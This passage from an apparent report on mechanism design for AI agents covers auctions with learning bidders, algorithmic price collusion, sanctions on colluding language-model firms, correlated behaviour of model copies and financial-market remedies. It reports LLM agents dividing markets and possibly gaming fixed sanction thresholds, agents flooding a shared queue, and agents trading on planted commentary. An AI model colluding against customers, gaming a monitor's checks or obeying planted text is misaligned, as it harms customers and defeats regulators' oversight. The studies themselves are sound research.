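Suppose a city wants to give a loading bay to whichever of two delivery firms values it more. The bay is worth 10 to the first firm and 6 to the second, but the city doesn't know this, and if it asked, both would exaggerate. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both firms bid honestly, the first wins, pays 6 and gains 4. Neither firm could do better by changing its bid while the other bids honestly. The first would still pay 6 with any other bid above 6, and would lose the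 bay with any bid below 6. The second could win only by bidding more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to it.

The same reasoning works for any values. A firm's bid determines whether the firm wins but not what it pays, so honest bidding is best whatever the other firm does.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so each firm has to guess what the other will bid. Suppose each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. At equilibrium, each firm bids half its value. If the firm with a value of 10 bids b, it wins with probability b/10 and earns (10 − b) × b/10 on average, which is highest at a bid of 5.

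The auctioneer could do this calculation for the firms by asking for their values and entering bids of half those amounts. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because misreporting would only replace a firm's bid with one it already had no reason to choose. This is an example of the revelation principle, which economists worked out between 1973 and 1979. If a mechanism produces some outcome at equilibrium, another mechanism produces the same outcome at an equilibrium in which every player reports its private information honestly. A designer therefore needs to search only among mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, because if none of them gives the desired outcome, no other mechanism will.

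The revelation principle guarantees that one equilibrium is honest, but the same mechanism may have others. Novikov's survey distinguishes rules that produce the desired outcome at some equilibrium from rules that produce it at every equilibrium. The second-price auction produces it only at some. For example, if one firm bids 10 and the other bids 0, the price is 0 and neither firm gains by changing its bid. These other equilibria matter little if bidders understand the auction and bid honestly, but learning agents can end up in them.

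### Misleading one's own agent

An advertiser that uses a bidding agent typically tells it what a click is worth and lets it choose the bids. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that in second-price auctions the advertiser can often do better by misreporting that value, even though the agent handles the strategy.

In one experiment, two agents that used multiplicative weights bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions. The item was worth 1 to one operator and 0.5 to the other. The agent with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5, and from then on it won every time. The other agent then earned nothing whatever it bid, so its weights stopped changing. Its bids stayed scattered between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more near the top because of a few early wins. These losing bids set the price, so the winner paid only about 0.27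 on average, when honest bidding would have brought the seller 0.5.

An operator can take advantage of this. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to one operator and 0.5 to another. If both are honest, the first operator always loses. If it tells its agent that the item is worth 1, the agent always wins, pays about 0.27 and earns its operator about 0.13 per auction. A bigger exaggeration lowers the price further, because the other agent then has even fewer early wins to learn from. This defeats the purpose of choosing this format, which was to give the item to the bidder that values it most.

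First-price auctions don't have this problem. The winner pays its own bid, so the agent with the higher value keeps lowering its bid until the other agent sometimes wins. The other agent learns from those wins to bid higher, and the price settles near 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the winner ends up paying about the second-highest value if the agents' play settles into a stable pattern. The proof covers two-bidder auctions in which the agents use algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, that rarely repeat actions with poor past results. For the operators, the first-price auction then works like a second-price auction with honest bids, so neither gains by misleading its agent.

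Low external regret alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both operators, and their agents always bid the same amount as each other, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average, while the best fixed bid would have earned about 0.27. Neither agent has any external regret, but the seller gets an average of 0.46, compared with nearly 1 under competition. Agents with low swap regret can't sustain this pattern, because every correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction gives the competitive price. This is another reason for auditors to test for swap regret.

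The honesty result also fails when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots at once. One operator then exaggerates its value as much as possible, and the other understates its own. The seller gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both operators are honest, and the bidders keep the other 89%.

Misreporting can also backfire. Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to misreport, and in equilibrium both firms report a cost of 2/5, each agent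 produces 1/5, and each firm earns only 1/50. Customers benefit, because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. To predict such a market, a regulator therefore has to analyse the game between the firms as well as the game between their agents.

Some fixes address the losing agent's lack of feedback. Earlier work cited by Kolumbus and Nisan found that agents learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions if they all first bid at random for a long time. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) analyses a seller that occasionally switches to another auction format at random, which gives feedback to a bidder that would otherwise always lose. The drawback is that the seller sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value.

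No such repair helps if the agents can make side payments. In the loading-bay auction, the firm whose value is 10 could pay the other firm 1 per auction to bid nothing, and both would be better off. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that learning agents that can pay each other may drive the seller's revenue in a second-price auction to zero.

### Q-learning bidders and the opposite result

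In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning programs bidding for an item worth 1 to each, and found that second-price auctions earned the seller more than first-price auctions. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and after each auction they learned only whether they had won and their own payoff. At the equilibrium of a single auction, both bid 0.95 in either format. After a million auctions, the average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

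These programs had no memory of earlier bids, so they couldn't have learned to punish each other. When both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.25, it wins every auction and earns 0.75. The other earns nothing until it also bids 0.25, and then each earns 0.375. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the bid it has just made. Its estimate for 0.20 therefore still partly reflects the time when that bid earned 0.40, so both programs tend to drift back to it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, the bids kept cycling among low values.

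In a second-price auction, a program that beats a rival's bid of 0.20 pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95. It has no reason to lower its bid to just above the rival's, though it would in a first-price auction. The rival must then bid even higher to win again, so bids rise to the top of the range.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations before settling on this one. One was that programs might find it easier to learn a strategy that is best whatever the rival does, as honest bidding is in a second-price auction. But bids stayed competitive when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, with most of the weight on the lower one, even though no bid is then best whatever the rival does. Results were also much the same when programs experimented only with neighbouring bids. When programs started at low bids, they returned to high ones in the second-price auctions but not in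 the first-price auctions.

The first-price auctions became competitive when the auctioneer told bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. A program can use this information to calculate what every bid would have earned. It can then correct its outdated estimate, because the calculation shows that 0.20 would have lost against 0.25. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format. Data about rivals' prices can help sellers punish price cuts, but similar data restores competition here because the low bids come from faulty learning.

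### Choosing an auction format

The two studies used different learning rules and different values:

| | Kolumbus and Nisan | Banchio and Skrzypacz |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning rule** | Multiplicative weights | Q-learning |
| **What the agent learns from** | What every bid would have earned | What its own bid earned |
| **Value of the item to the two bidders** | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| **Competitive price** | 0.5 | 0.95 |
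| **Price in second-price auctions** | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| **Price in first-price auctions** | About 0.5 | 0.24 |

The second-price format fails when one agent always loses and has nothing to learn from. That didn't happen to the Q-learning programs, because the item was worth the same to both. The first-price format fails when agents rely on outdated estimates, and multiplicative weights avoids this by updating the weight on every possible bid after every auction. The findings are therefore compatible, and together they favour a first-price auction in which the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won, provided the agents use this information.

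Other experiments suggest that a regulator shouldn't rely too much on the auction format. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) simulated several kinds of bidding program under many different conditions. For Q-learning programs with constant values, the format made almost no difference to revenue, which suggests that the gap Banchio and Skrzypacz found depends on their settings. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used a more sophisticated method that uses information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more when bidders had to spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as programs on the major advertising platforms do.

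The number of bidders usually mattered much more than the auction format or the settings of the learning algorithm. Going from the low to the high number of bidders changed revenue by about 11% of its average in the basic Q-learning experiment, and by 29% in one of the others. Rawat also warns that programs with limited budgets bid low in a way that looks like collusion but needs the opposite remedy.

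Mixing algorithms can also help. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that bids in first-price auctions were significantly higher when a Q-learning program faced a different type of algorithm than when it faced a copy of itself.

It may be possible to design rules that work for many kinds of learner. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies a form of accidental coordination between learning programs and shows how to design auctions in which honest bidding is still the best strategy when such programs take part. The coordination also disappears if the programs experiment carefully or calculate what their other options would have earned, but a regulator seldom controls which algorithms bidders use.

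### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can influence its sellers' prices by choosing which products to show customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study two rules for making this choice. Under the simpler one, each customer sees only the cheapest products in a category. Amazon's "buy box" works similarly, featuring one seller of a product based heavily on price.

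If the sellers compete, this rule drives prices down to cost. Customers have fewer products to choose from, but they still gain as long as the platform hides no more than about 63% of the products. The rule also makes collusion harder, because a seller that undercuts the others wins all the customers. If the platform shows only one product, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the joint price, and five sellers need at least 0.8. Sellers that are patient enough can still collude, and then the rule harms customers, because the small drop in prices doesn't make up for the smaller choice.

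Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of Q-learning programs with a discount factor of 0.95. When the products were quite different, showing every customer only one product lowered prices by 7%, but consumer surplus also fell by about 7%. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and consumer surplus rose by 35%. This pattern largely held across 10,000 combinations of the programs' settings, where a slightly weaker version of the rule helped customers in more than four fifths of cases with close substitutes but in only about one in seven with more distinct products.

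The second rule also depends on past prices. The seller with the lowest price becomes the only one that customers see. It keeps this position in later periods unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. This protects a seller from retaliation when it cuts its price.

For example, suppose the featured seller earns 100 a period at the joint price, so two colluding sellers average 50 each. The platform sets the margin at 3, and a featured seller that charges 3 earns 60. If one of the sellers charges 3, its rival can't undercut it by more than 3 without charging a negative price. That seller is therefore sure of earning 60 every period, which is more than its share of the collusive profit. Both sellers have this option, so they won't keep to the joint price, however patient they are.

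In the simulations, this rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75%, even with patient programs. In the version published in 2023, Johnson and colleagues conclude that platforms may need rules of this kind, which depend on past behaviour and do not treat all sellers equally. Such rules stop the programs from taking turns to serve the market and sharing the profit.

A drawback of this unequal treatment is that a new seller that is slightly more efficient than the featured one may be unable to undercut it by the required margin, so customers keep buying from the less efficient seller. The platform also needs a reason to adopt the rule. Johnson and colleagues find that a rule that helps customers can also raise the platform's profit, but this depends on how the platform earns money. A regulator might have to require the rule where it would not raise the platform's profit.

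### Published rules and sanctions for language models

A designer can also attach penalties directly to signs of collusion. *Institutional AI* tested this with language models that ran two firms making the same two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The agents chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered the price. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making only its cheaper product. Competing firms would also specialise somewhat, each making about 64% of the total output of its cheaper product, so the researchers counted only specialisation and market concentration beyond the competitive level as signs of collusion.

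They compared three sets of conditions:

- In the ungoverned markets, the agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit.
- In the second group, the agents also received a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output.
- In the third group, a published set of rules specified what would count as evidence of collusion and what would follow. A program with no language model in it checked each round's outputs. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines.

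The sanctions in the third group were designed to make collusion unprofitable, which requires the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost to be at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 a round and the chance of a sanction is 50%, the sanction has to cost at least 200. In every round, the agents also received a notice of their current status, the penalties they had paid and how to return to good standing.

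Each group had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and each other. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the ungoverned runs, 44% of the runs with a prohibition and 6% of the runs with sanctions. The average severity, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 3.1, 3.0 and 1.8, respectively. Sanctions reduced average severity in all six pairings of models. The prohibition alone had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The researchers stopped changing the rules after pilot runs and collected fresh data for the comparison, so they did not tune the rules to these results.

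The threat of sanctions alone didn't prevent violations. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

Clear and repeated instructions, rather than the fines, may account for part of the effect, because the notices told firms to diversify their production and no group received the notices without the fines. The experiment also measured success by the same signs that triggered the penalties. Two firms that each cut their output of both products by the same amount would raise prices while appearing fully diversified. The severity score would not register this, although the program's check for firms whose outputs stayed unusually similar might catch it.

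*Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. It doesn't report how much customers gained. The firms' total profit fell by 16% with sanctions, but the fines may account for some of the drop.

### An unused agent that changes the rules

If a regulator chooses the best rules for the agents now available, operators have a reason to influence which agents are available. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each pick a language model to bargain for them over how to divide a sum. The regulator sets the bargaining rules, such as whether the models can exchange messages and whether there is a deadline, to make the result as fair as possible. With four models available, it picks a format the paper labels Market 4, which gives Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.

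Alice then releases a fifth model. If the regulator kept Market 4, Alice would use the new model and the fairness score would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to Market 8, where the score is 0.990. Alice gains from releasing the new model even though neither of them uses it in Market 8, where she gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 50,000 simulated games, based on records of 13 language models bargaining, trading and persuading. They added one model at a time to the set that both players could choose from. Sometimes this made one player better off and the other worse off, and in about a third of those cases neither player used the new model. When the regulator left its rules unchanged after a new model was added, the result it cared about got worse in about 40% of cases.

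These figures show how often such shifts are possible, but not how often anyone would try to cause one. To cause one deliberately, Alice would have to predict both the regulator's choice and the resulting equilibrium. In the example, the regulator also knows every payoff and always adopts the highest-scoring rule, even when the difference is only 0.014. A regulator could make manipulation harder by changing its rules only for larger improvements. It could also keep Market 4 and ban the new model there, although a ban is hard to enforce once anyone can download the model.

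### What contracts cannot distinguish

Mechanisms also have a limit that exists even without strategic release. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts. Any contract or rule treats some situations as the same because nobody can describe or verify the difference, but the best action may differ between them. If it does, and no available mechanism makes the best actions an equilibrium in all of those situations, some loss remains however well the designer chooses the rules.

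Suppose that two firms' agents do software tasks for each other, and that half of the tasks are hard. Careful work on a hard task costs the agent that does it 3 and is worth 6 to the other firm. On an easy task, careful work costs 2 and is worth only 1. Agents should therefore be careful with hard tasks only. But only the agent that does a task knows whether it is hard, and a contract can depend only on whether the work was careful. These are the results if the firm that benefits pays for careful work and each agent serves only its own firm:

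| Payment for careful work | Tasks done carefully | Average gain per firm per task |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | None | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Easy tasks only | −0.5 |
| More than 3 | All tasks | 1 |
| Best possible outcome | Hard tasks only | 1.5 |

The contract could also require the agent to report what kind of task it has. An honest agent would do careful work on hard tasks only if that paid at least 3 more than reporting an easy task. But then an agent with an easy task would gain by calling it hard and doing the careful work, which costs it only 2. By the revelation principle, a more elaborate scheme that relies on the same information cannot succeed either. The firms lose at least 0.5 per task.

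The loss depends on what each agent knows. If both agents knew whether a task was hard, the contract could require both to report it and fine them if their reports differed. Each would then do best to be honest if it expected the other to be honest, and the firms could reach 1.5. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that self-interested agents will sometimes miss the best outcome under every available mechanism. This assumption is very close to the conclusion. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if contracts can cover every situation, or if payments of any size can depend on the right outcome. They argue that real contracts are rarely so complete, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how large the losses usually are.

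### Agents that care about others

Huang and colleagues propose to close this gap with prosocial agents, which give weight to the other players' gains as well as their own operator's. In the software example, suppose an agent gives the other firm's gains more than half the weight it gives its own firm's. It will work carefully on hard tasks, because more than half of 6 exceeds the cost of 3. It will not do so on easy tasks, because even the full gain of 1 is less than the cost of 2. If both agents are like this, the firms get 1.5 per task without a contract.

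Contracts still help, because they reduce how prosocial the agents need to be. With a payment of 1.5 for careful work, a weight of just over one third is enough.

Huang and colleagues also tested prosocial language models in simulations of a shared resource and in some of the stories that Cobben and colleagues wrote. In the resource simulations, prosocial agents earned more together and were less likely to exhaust the resource, with every type of contract and every model tested. But earlier research that the paper cites proved that altruism can make outcomes worse in certain traffic games, where no road is the cooperative choice in itself.

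The results also depend on whose welfare the agents give weight to. If both sellers in the duopoly used agents that weighted the rival's profit half as much as their own, the equilibrium price would rise from 4 to 4.6. With equal weights, it would reach the joint price of 5.5. A regulator would want pricing agents to give weight to customers' welfare or, failing that, to give none to rival sellers' profits.

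Even where prosocial agents would benefit everyone, a firm may not want to use one. The average payoffs per task in the software example, without a contract, are:

| | Firm 2's agent is prosocial | Firm 2's agent is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's agent is prosocial** | 1.5 each | Firm 1 loses 1.5, firm 2 gains 3 |
| **Firm 1's agent is self-interested** | Firm 1 gains 3, firm 2 loses 1.5 | 0 each |

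This is a prisoner's dilemma between the operators, like the earlier choice between loyal agents and agents that serve everyone. The payment of 1.5 halves the prosocial firm's loss, but a firm still earns more with a self-interested agent whatever the other firm does. The paper's theory assumes that all agents have the same degree of concern for others, so it doesn't cover these mixed pairs. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and they call for ways to certify to counterparties how cooperative an agent is.

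If certificates were reliable, a firm could restrict its prosocial agent to partners whose agents were also certified. Two certified firms would get 1.5 each, and a firm without a certificate would get nothing, so firms would have a reason to adopt prosocial agents voluntarily. A developer that supplied both firms could also build this concern for others into its model, as long as neither firm could remove it or switch to a more loyal product.

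Certifying the model would not be enough, however, because operators can also mislead their own agents. A firm could tell a certified agent that careful work on a hard task costs 7 when it actually costs 3. The agent would still give weight to the other firm's interests, but it would never do the careful work because it would believe the cost exceeded the benefit of 6. A certifier would therefore also have to check what operators tell their agents.

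## When many agents act alike at the same moment

Honest agents that care about each other can still get in each other's way if they all do the same thing at once. The two self-driving cars that maximised their passengers' combined payoff could expect a total of 6.4 if each chose its road at random, independently of the other. If both cars run the same software on the same inputs and always choose the same road, their total is at most 6.

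A Nash equilibrium in which players randomise also assumes that they choose independently. The analyst multiplies the players' probabilities together to work out how often each outcome occurs. This calculation can be wrong for copies of one model, because their choices may be correlated when they receive similar inputs.

### Ten agents and one channel

Suppose ten agents share a channel that carries one message at a time. If two or more agents send at the same moment, all their messages are lost. If each agent sends with probability 0.1, a message gets through when exactly one of them sends, which has a probability of

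10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.39.

Nobody sends 35% of the time, and messages collide the other 26%.

Ten agents that each send a message with probability 0.1 can be in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a delivered message is worth 1 to its sender and each attempt costs 0.387. An attempt succeeds if the nine other agents stay silent, which has a probability of 0.9⁹ = 0.387. An agent therefore breaks even on average by sending, and can't gain by sending more or less often.

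If the ten agents are copies that always make the same choice, and each still sends 10% of the time, then either all ten send and their messages collide, or none sends. No message ever gets through. An inspector who watched only one agent would see it send 10% of the time, as it should at equilibrium.

Adding a second model may not help. If five agents use one model and five use another, still no message gets through, because the agents on each model send five messages at once or none. If nine agents use one model and the tenth uses another, the tenth gets a message through when it sends and the others don't, which happens 9% of the time.

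Linked choices can help agents as well as harm them. If a scheduler names one agent each round and only that agent sends, a message gets through in every round. This is a correlated equilibrium, since the named agent gains by sending and any other agent would only lose by causing a collision. Copies can also do well when players need to match, as the two firms choosing a negotiating format did. They do badly when they need to act differently, as the smaller models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did.

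### What Anthropic observed

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so copies don't always give the same answer. But in its 2026 experiments, Anthropic found that copies often make the same choice even with a huge range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They could have talked to each other first, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

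In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

The most extreme case was a job queue for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

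Anthropic attributes the flooded queue to conformity, but agents built on different models might have flooded it too. If an agent gets its jobs through sooner by asking more often, it has a reason to do so whatever the others do. The queue is then also a social dilemma, and making the agents less alike would not remove that incentive.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

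### Errors that do not average out

Models from different developers can also behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If these remainders have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

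(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The average of ten such agents would have a variance of about 0.011, and the average of a thousand would have about 0.010. For independent agents, the figures would be 0.002 and 0.00002. However many correlated agents take part, their average is only about as reliable as that of two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

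Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. This evidence is limited because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs. None of the seven is among today's strongest models.

Agreement among agents can also be useful. In a simulated market with accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what it was with random traders alone. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would obey planted text.

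Agents can act alike without imitating each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is reassuring if each agent has different information. But if they all read the same news and interpret it the same way, they may still all sell at once.

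### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated traders can also destabilise a market without sharing a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a leading index of American share prices fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes on 6 May 2010 and then quickly rebounded. The official findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the two American market regulators, completed that September.

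Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

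High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts. They soon began selling too, and rapidly passed many contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders double the volume by trading with each other, the program sells 3,600, even though the market can absorb no more than before.

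In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes.

### What financial authorities have said

In 2025 and 2026, several authorities warned that shared AI models could make financial firms act alike at the same time. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) says that reliance on a few pre-trained models may lead institutions to behave similarly and amplify market correlations. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, notes that there is still little empirical evidence of such effects. Few of the authorities it surveyed collect data on the problem. Because no direct measure is available, the Board suggests indirect ones, such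 as counting how many institutions use each popular model.

Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks could increase rapidly. In a speech that June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But trading agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

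The warnings continued in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised concerns about traders using a few models trained on overlapping data. Barr also warned that agents might move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond.

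All of these warnings are about what could happen. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

### Remedies in a simulated market

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested several remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' money and hold 5% of the stock market. The agents get their opinions of shares from a few models. Many also follow automatic rules, such as halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. These are the changes that each remedy made to that fall:

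| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No clear effect |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions, at the highest level tested | 12% larger |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' trading when their combined volume is high | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's automatic rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

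Changing the providers had little effect because shared opinions mostly move money from one stock to another. The whole market falls when agents cut their total holdings at the same time, which the automatic rules made them do in the simulation.

These results come from one researcher's simulations, without data on real agents' trades, but the combined remedy reduced the fall by 59–70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions. The results also cast doubt on counting each model's users as a way to predict falls. Across 240 simulated markets, the concentration of providers did not predict later falls, while an index based mainly on the agents' combined trading explained just over half of the variation in them.

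### Rate limits

A rate limit addresses overuse by capping how often an agent may act. If each program in Anthropic's queue had made one request a minute instead of 30 a second, the total would have been about 1,300 requests instead of 2.4 million. But a rate limit doesn't stop agents from acting at the same moment. If ten copies are each allowed to send one message every ten rounds, they can still all choose the same round.

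A simple limit also makes urgent jobs wait as long as trivial ones. If the limit applies to each agent, an operator can get around it by running more agents. A limit on each operator prevents this only if the system can verify who runs each agent.

Kohli's trading cap is a rate limit that applies only when the agents' combined trading is heavy. The strictest version reduced the fall by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of days. A looser version reduced it by 27% and applied on about 10% of days. When Kohli combined a cap with slower trades and varied rules, the cap applied on fewer than 1% of days.

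### Random delays

Random delays make it less likely that agents act at the same moment. Suppose each of the ten agents on the channel has one message and picks one of the next ten rounds at random. Each message has a 39% chance of getting through, so about four of the ten arrive. With 100 rounds, about nine arrive, but the average wait rises from about five rounds to about 50.

Language models are bad at choosing at random, so the random numbers should come from outside the model. Otherwise the copies might all pick the same delay.

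In a falling market, an operator that skips the delay can sell before the price drops further, so an exchange or regulator would have to enforce the delay. If all the agents are going to sell, a delay won't stop them, but it gives buyers more time to arrive.

Varying the rules that trigger a sale has a similar effect. One client's agent might sell after a loss of 12% and another's after 18%, so both clients keep some protection but their agents sell at different times. In Kohli's simulation, varied settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and slower trading worked best for rules that respond to losses. Adding noise to the agents' opinions made them trade far more often, and the highest level of noise tested cost clients the equivalent of more than 2% a year.

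### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people and slower programs time to respond. During the 2010 crash, the futures price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, as Duffy (2010) told the US Senate's banking committee. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders place new orders and led to the rally. CME was describing its own safety feature, but the recovery did begin after the pause.

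The pause worked because other traders were willing to buy. If most traders were agents with the same model and the same news, they might start selling again when trading resumed. A halt also prevents everyone from trading, including people who urgently need cash, and gives traders who expect it a reason to sell before it begins.

Halts can also come too late, or not at all. In Kohli's market, a rule stopped the agents from pushing prices down further once the market had fallen 7% in a day. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused falls of only about 2%, so many of these falls would not trigger such a rule by themselves.

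Breeden says the Bank of England's simulations could explore whether markets need something like a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. But if AI agents also supplied many of the buy orders, switching them all off would remove those orders.

### A shared place to coordinate

Agents that can see each other's plans can take turns, which raises the share of rounds in which a message gets through the channel from 39% to 100%. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and how readily the model cooperates. A forum alone is not enough, because the agents that defected together could already communicate.

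In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents used a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws, and they learned to specialise. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately in assigned parts of the code found 21, but the forum agents also processed about four times as much text. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient.

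A forum can also help agents collude, as the pricing agents did when they used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. Because every agent reads the forum, a false message can mislead them all at once. A regulator can reduce both risks by limiting what agents may post. For example, a queue that hands out numbered places lets agents take turns without discussing prices.

### A mix of models

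Using several models limits the damage if one of them is faulty or compromised. Kohli cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. In the simulation, a compromised provider affected 5.7 times as much of the market at this level of concentration as in a diversified market.

Using a mix of models does less to reduce similarities that all the models share, such as the news they read or the rules their operators set. Kohli estimates that the agents' opinions are now equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, and that even perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5. Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either.

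Variety among models can also make coordination harder when agents need to match, as it did for the two models trained on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has a reason to use the most capable model available, even if the market would be safer with more variety. A regulator that wanted a mix might therefore have to make some firms use a model they consider worse.

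## What regulators can prohibit, test and penalise

A regulator needs legal authority to order firms to use different models, trade more slowly or change how they set prices. For pricing, that authority comes mainly from competition law, which legislators wrote with agreements between people in mind. As of late 2026, competition law covers software that pools rivals' confidential data much more clearly than it covers agents that separately learn to keep prices high.

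### Software as a go-between

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Prices that move together don't prove an agreement, because each seller may simply be responding to the others. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market.

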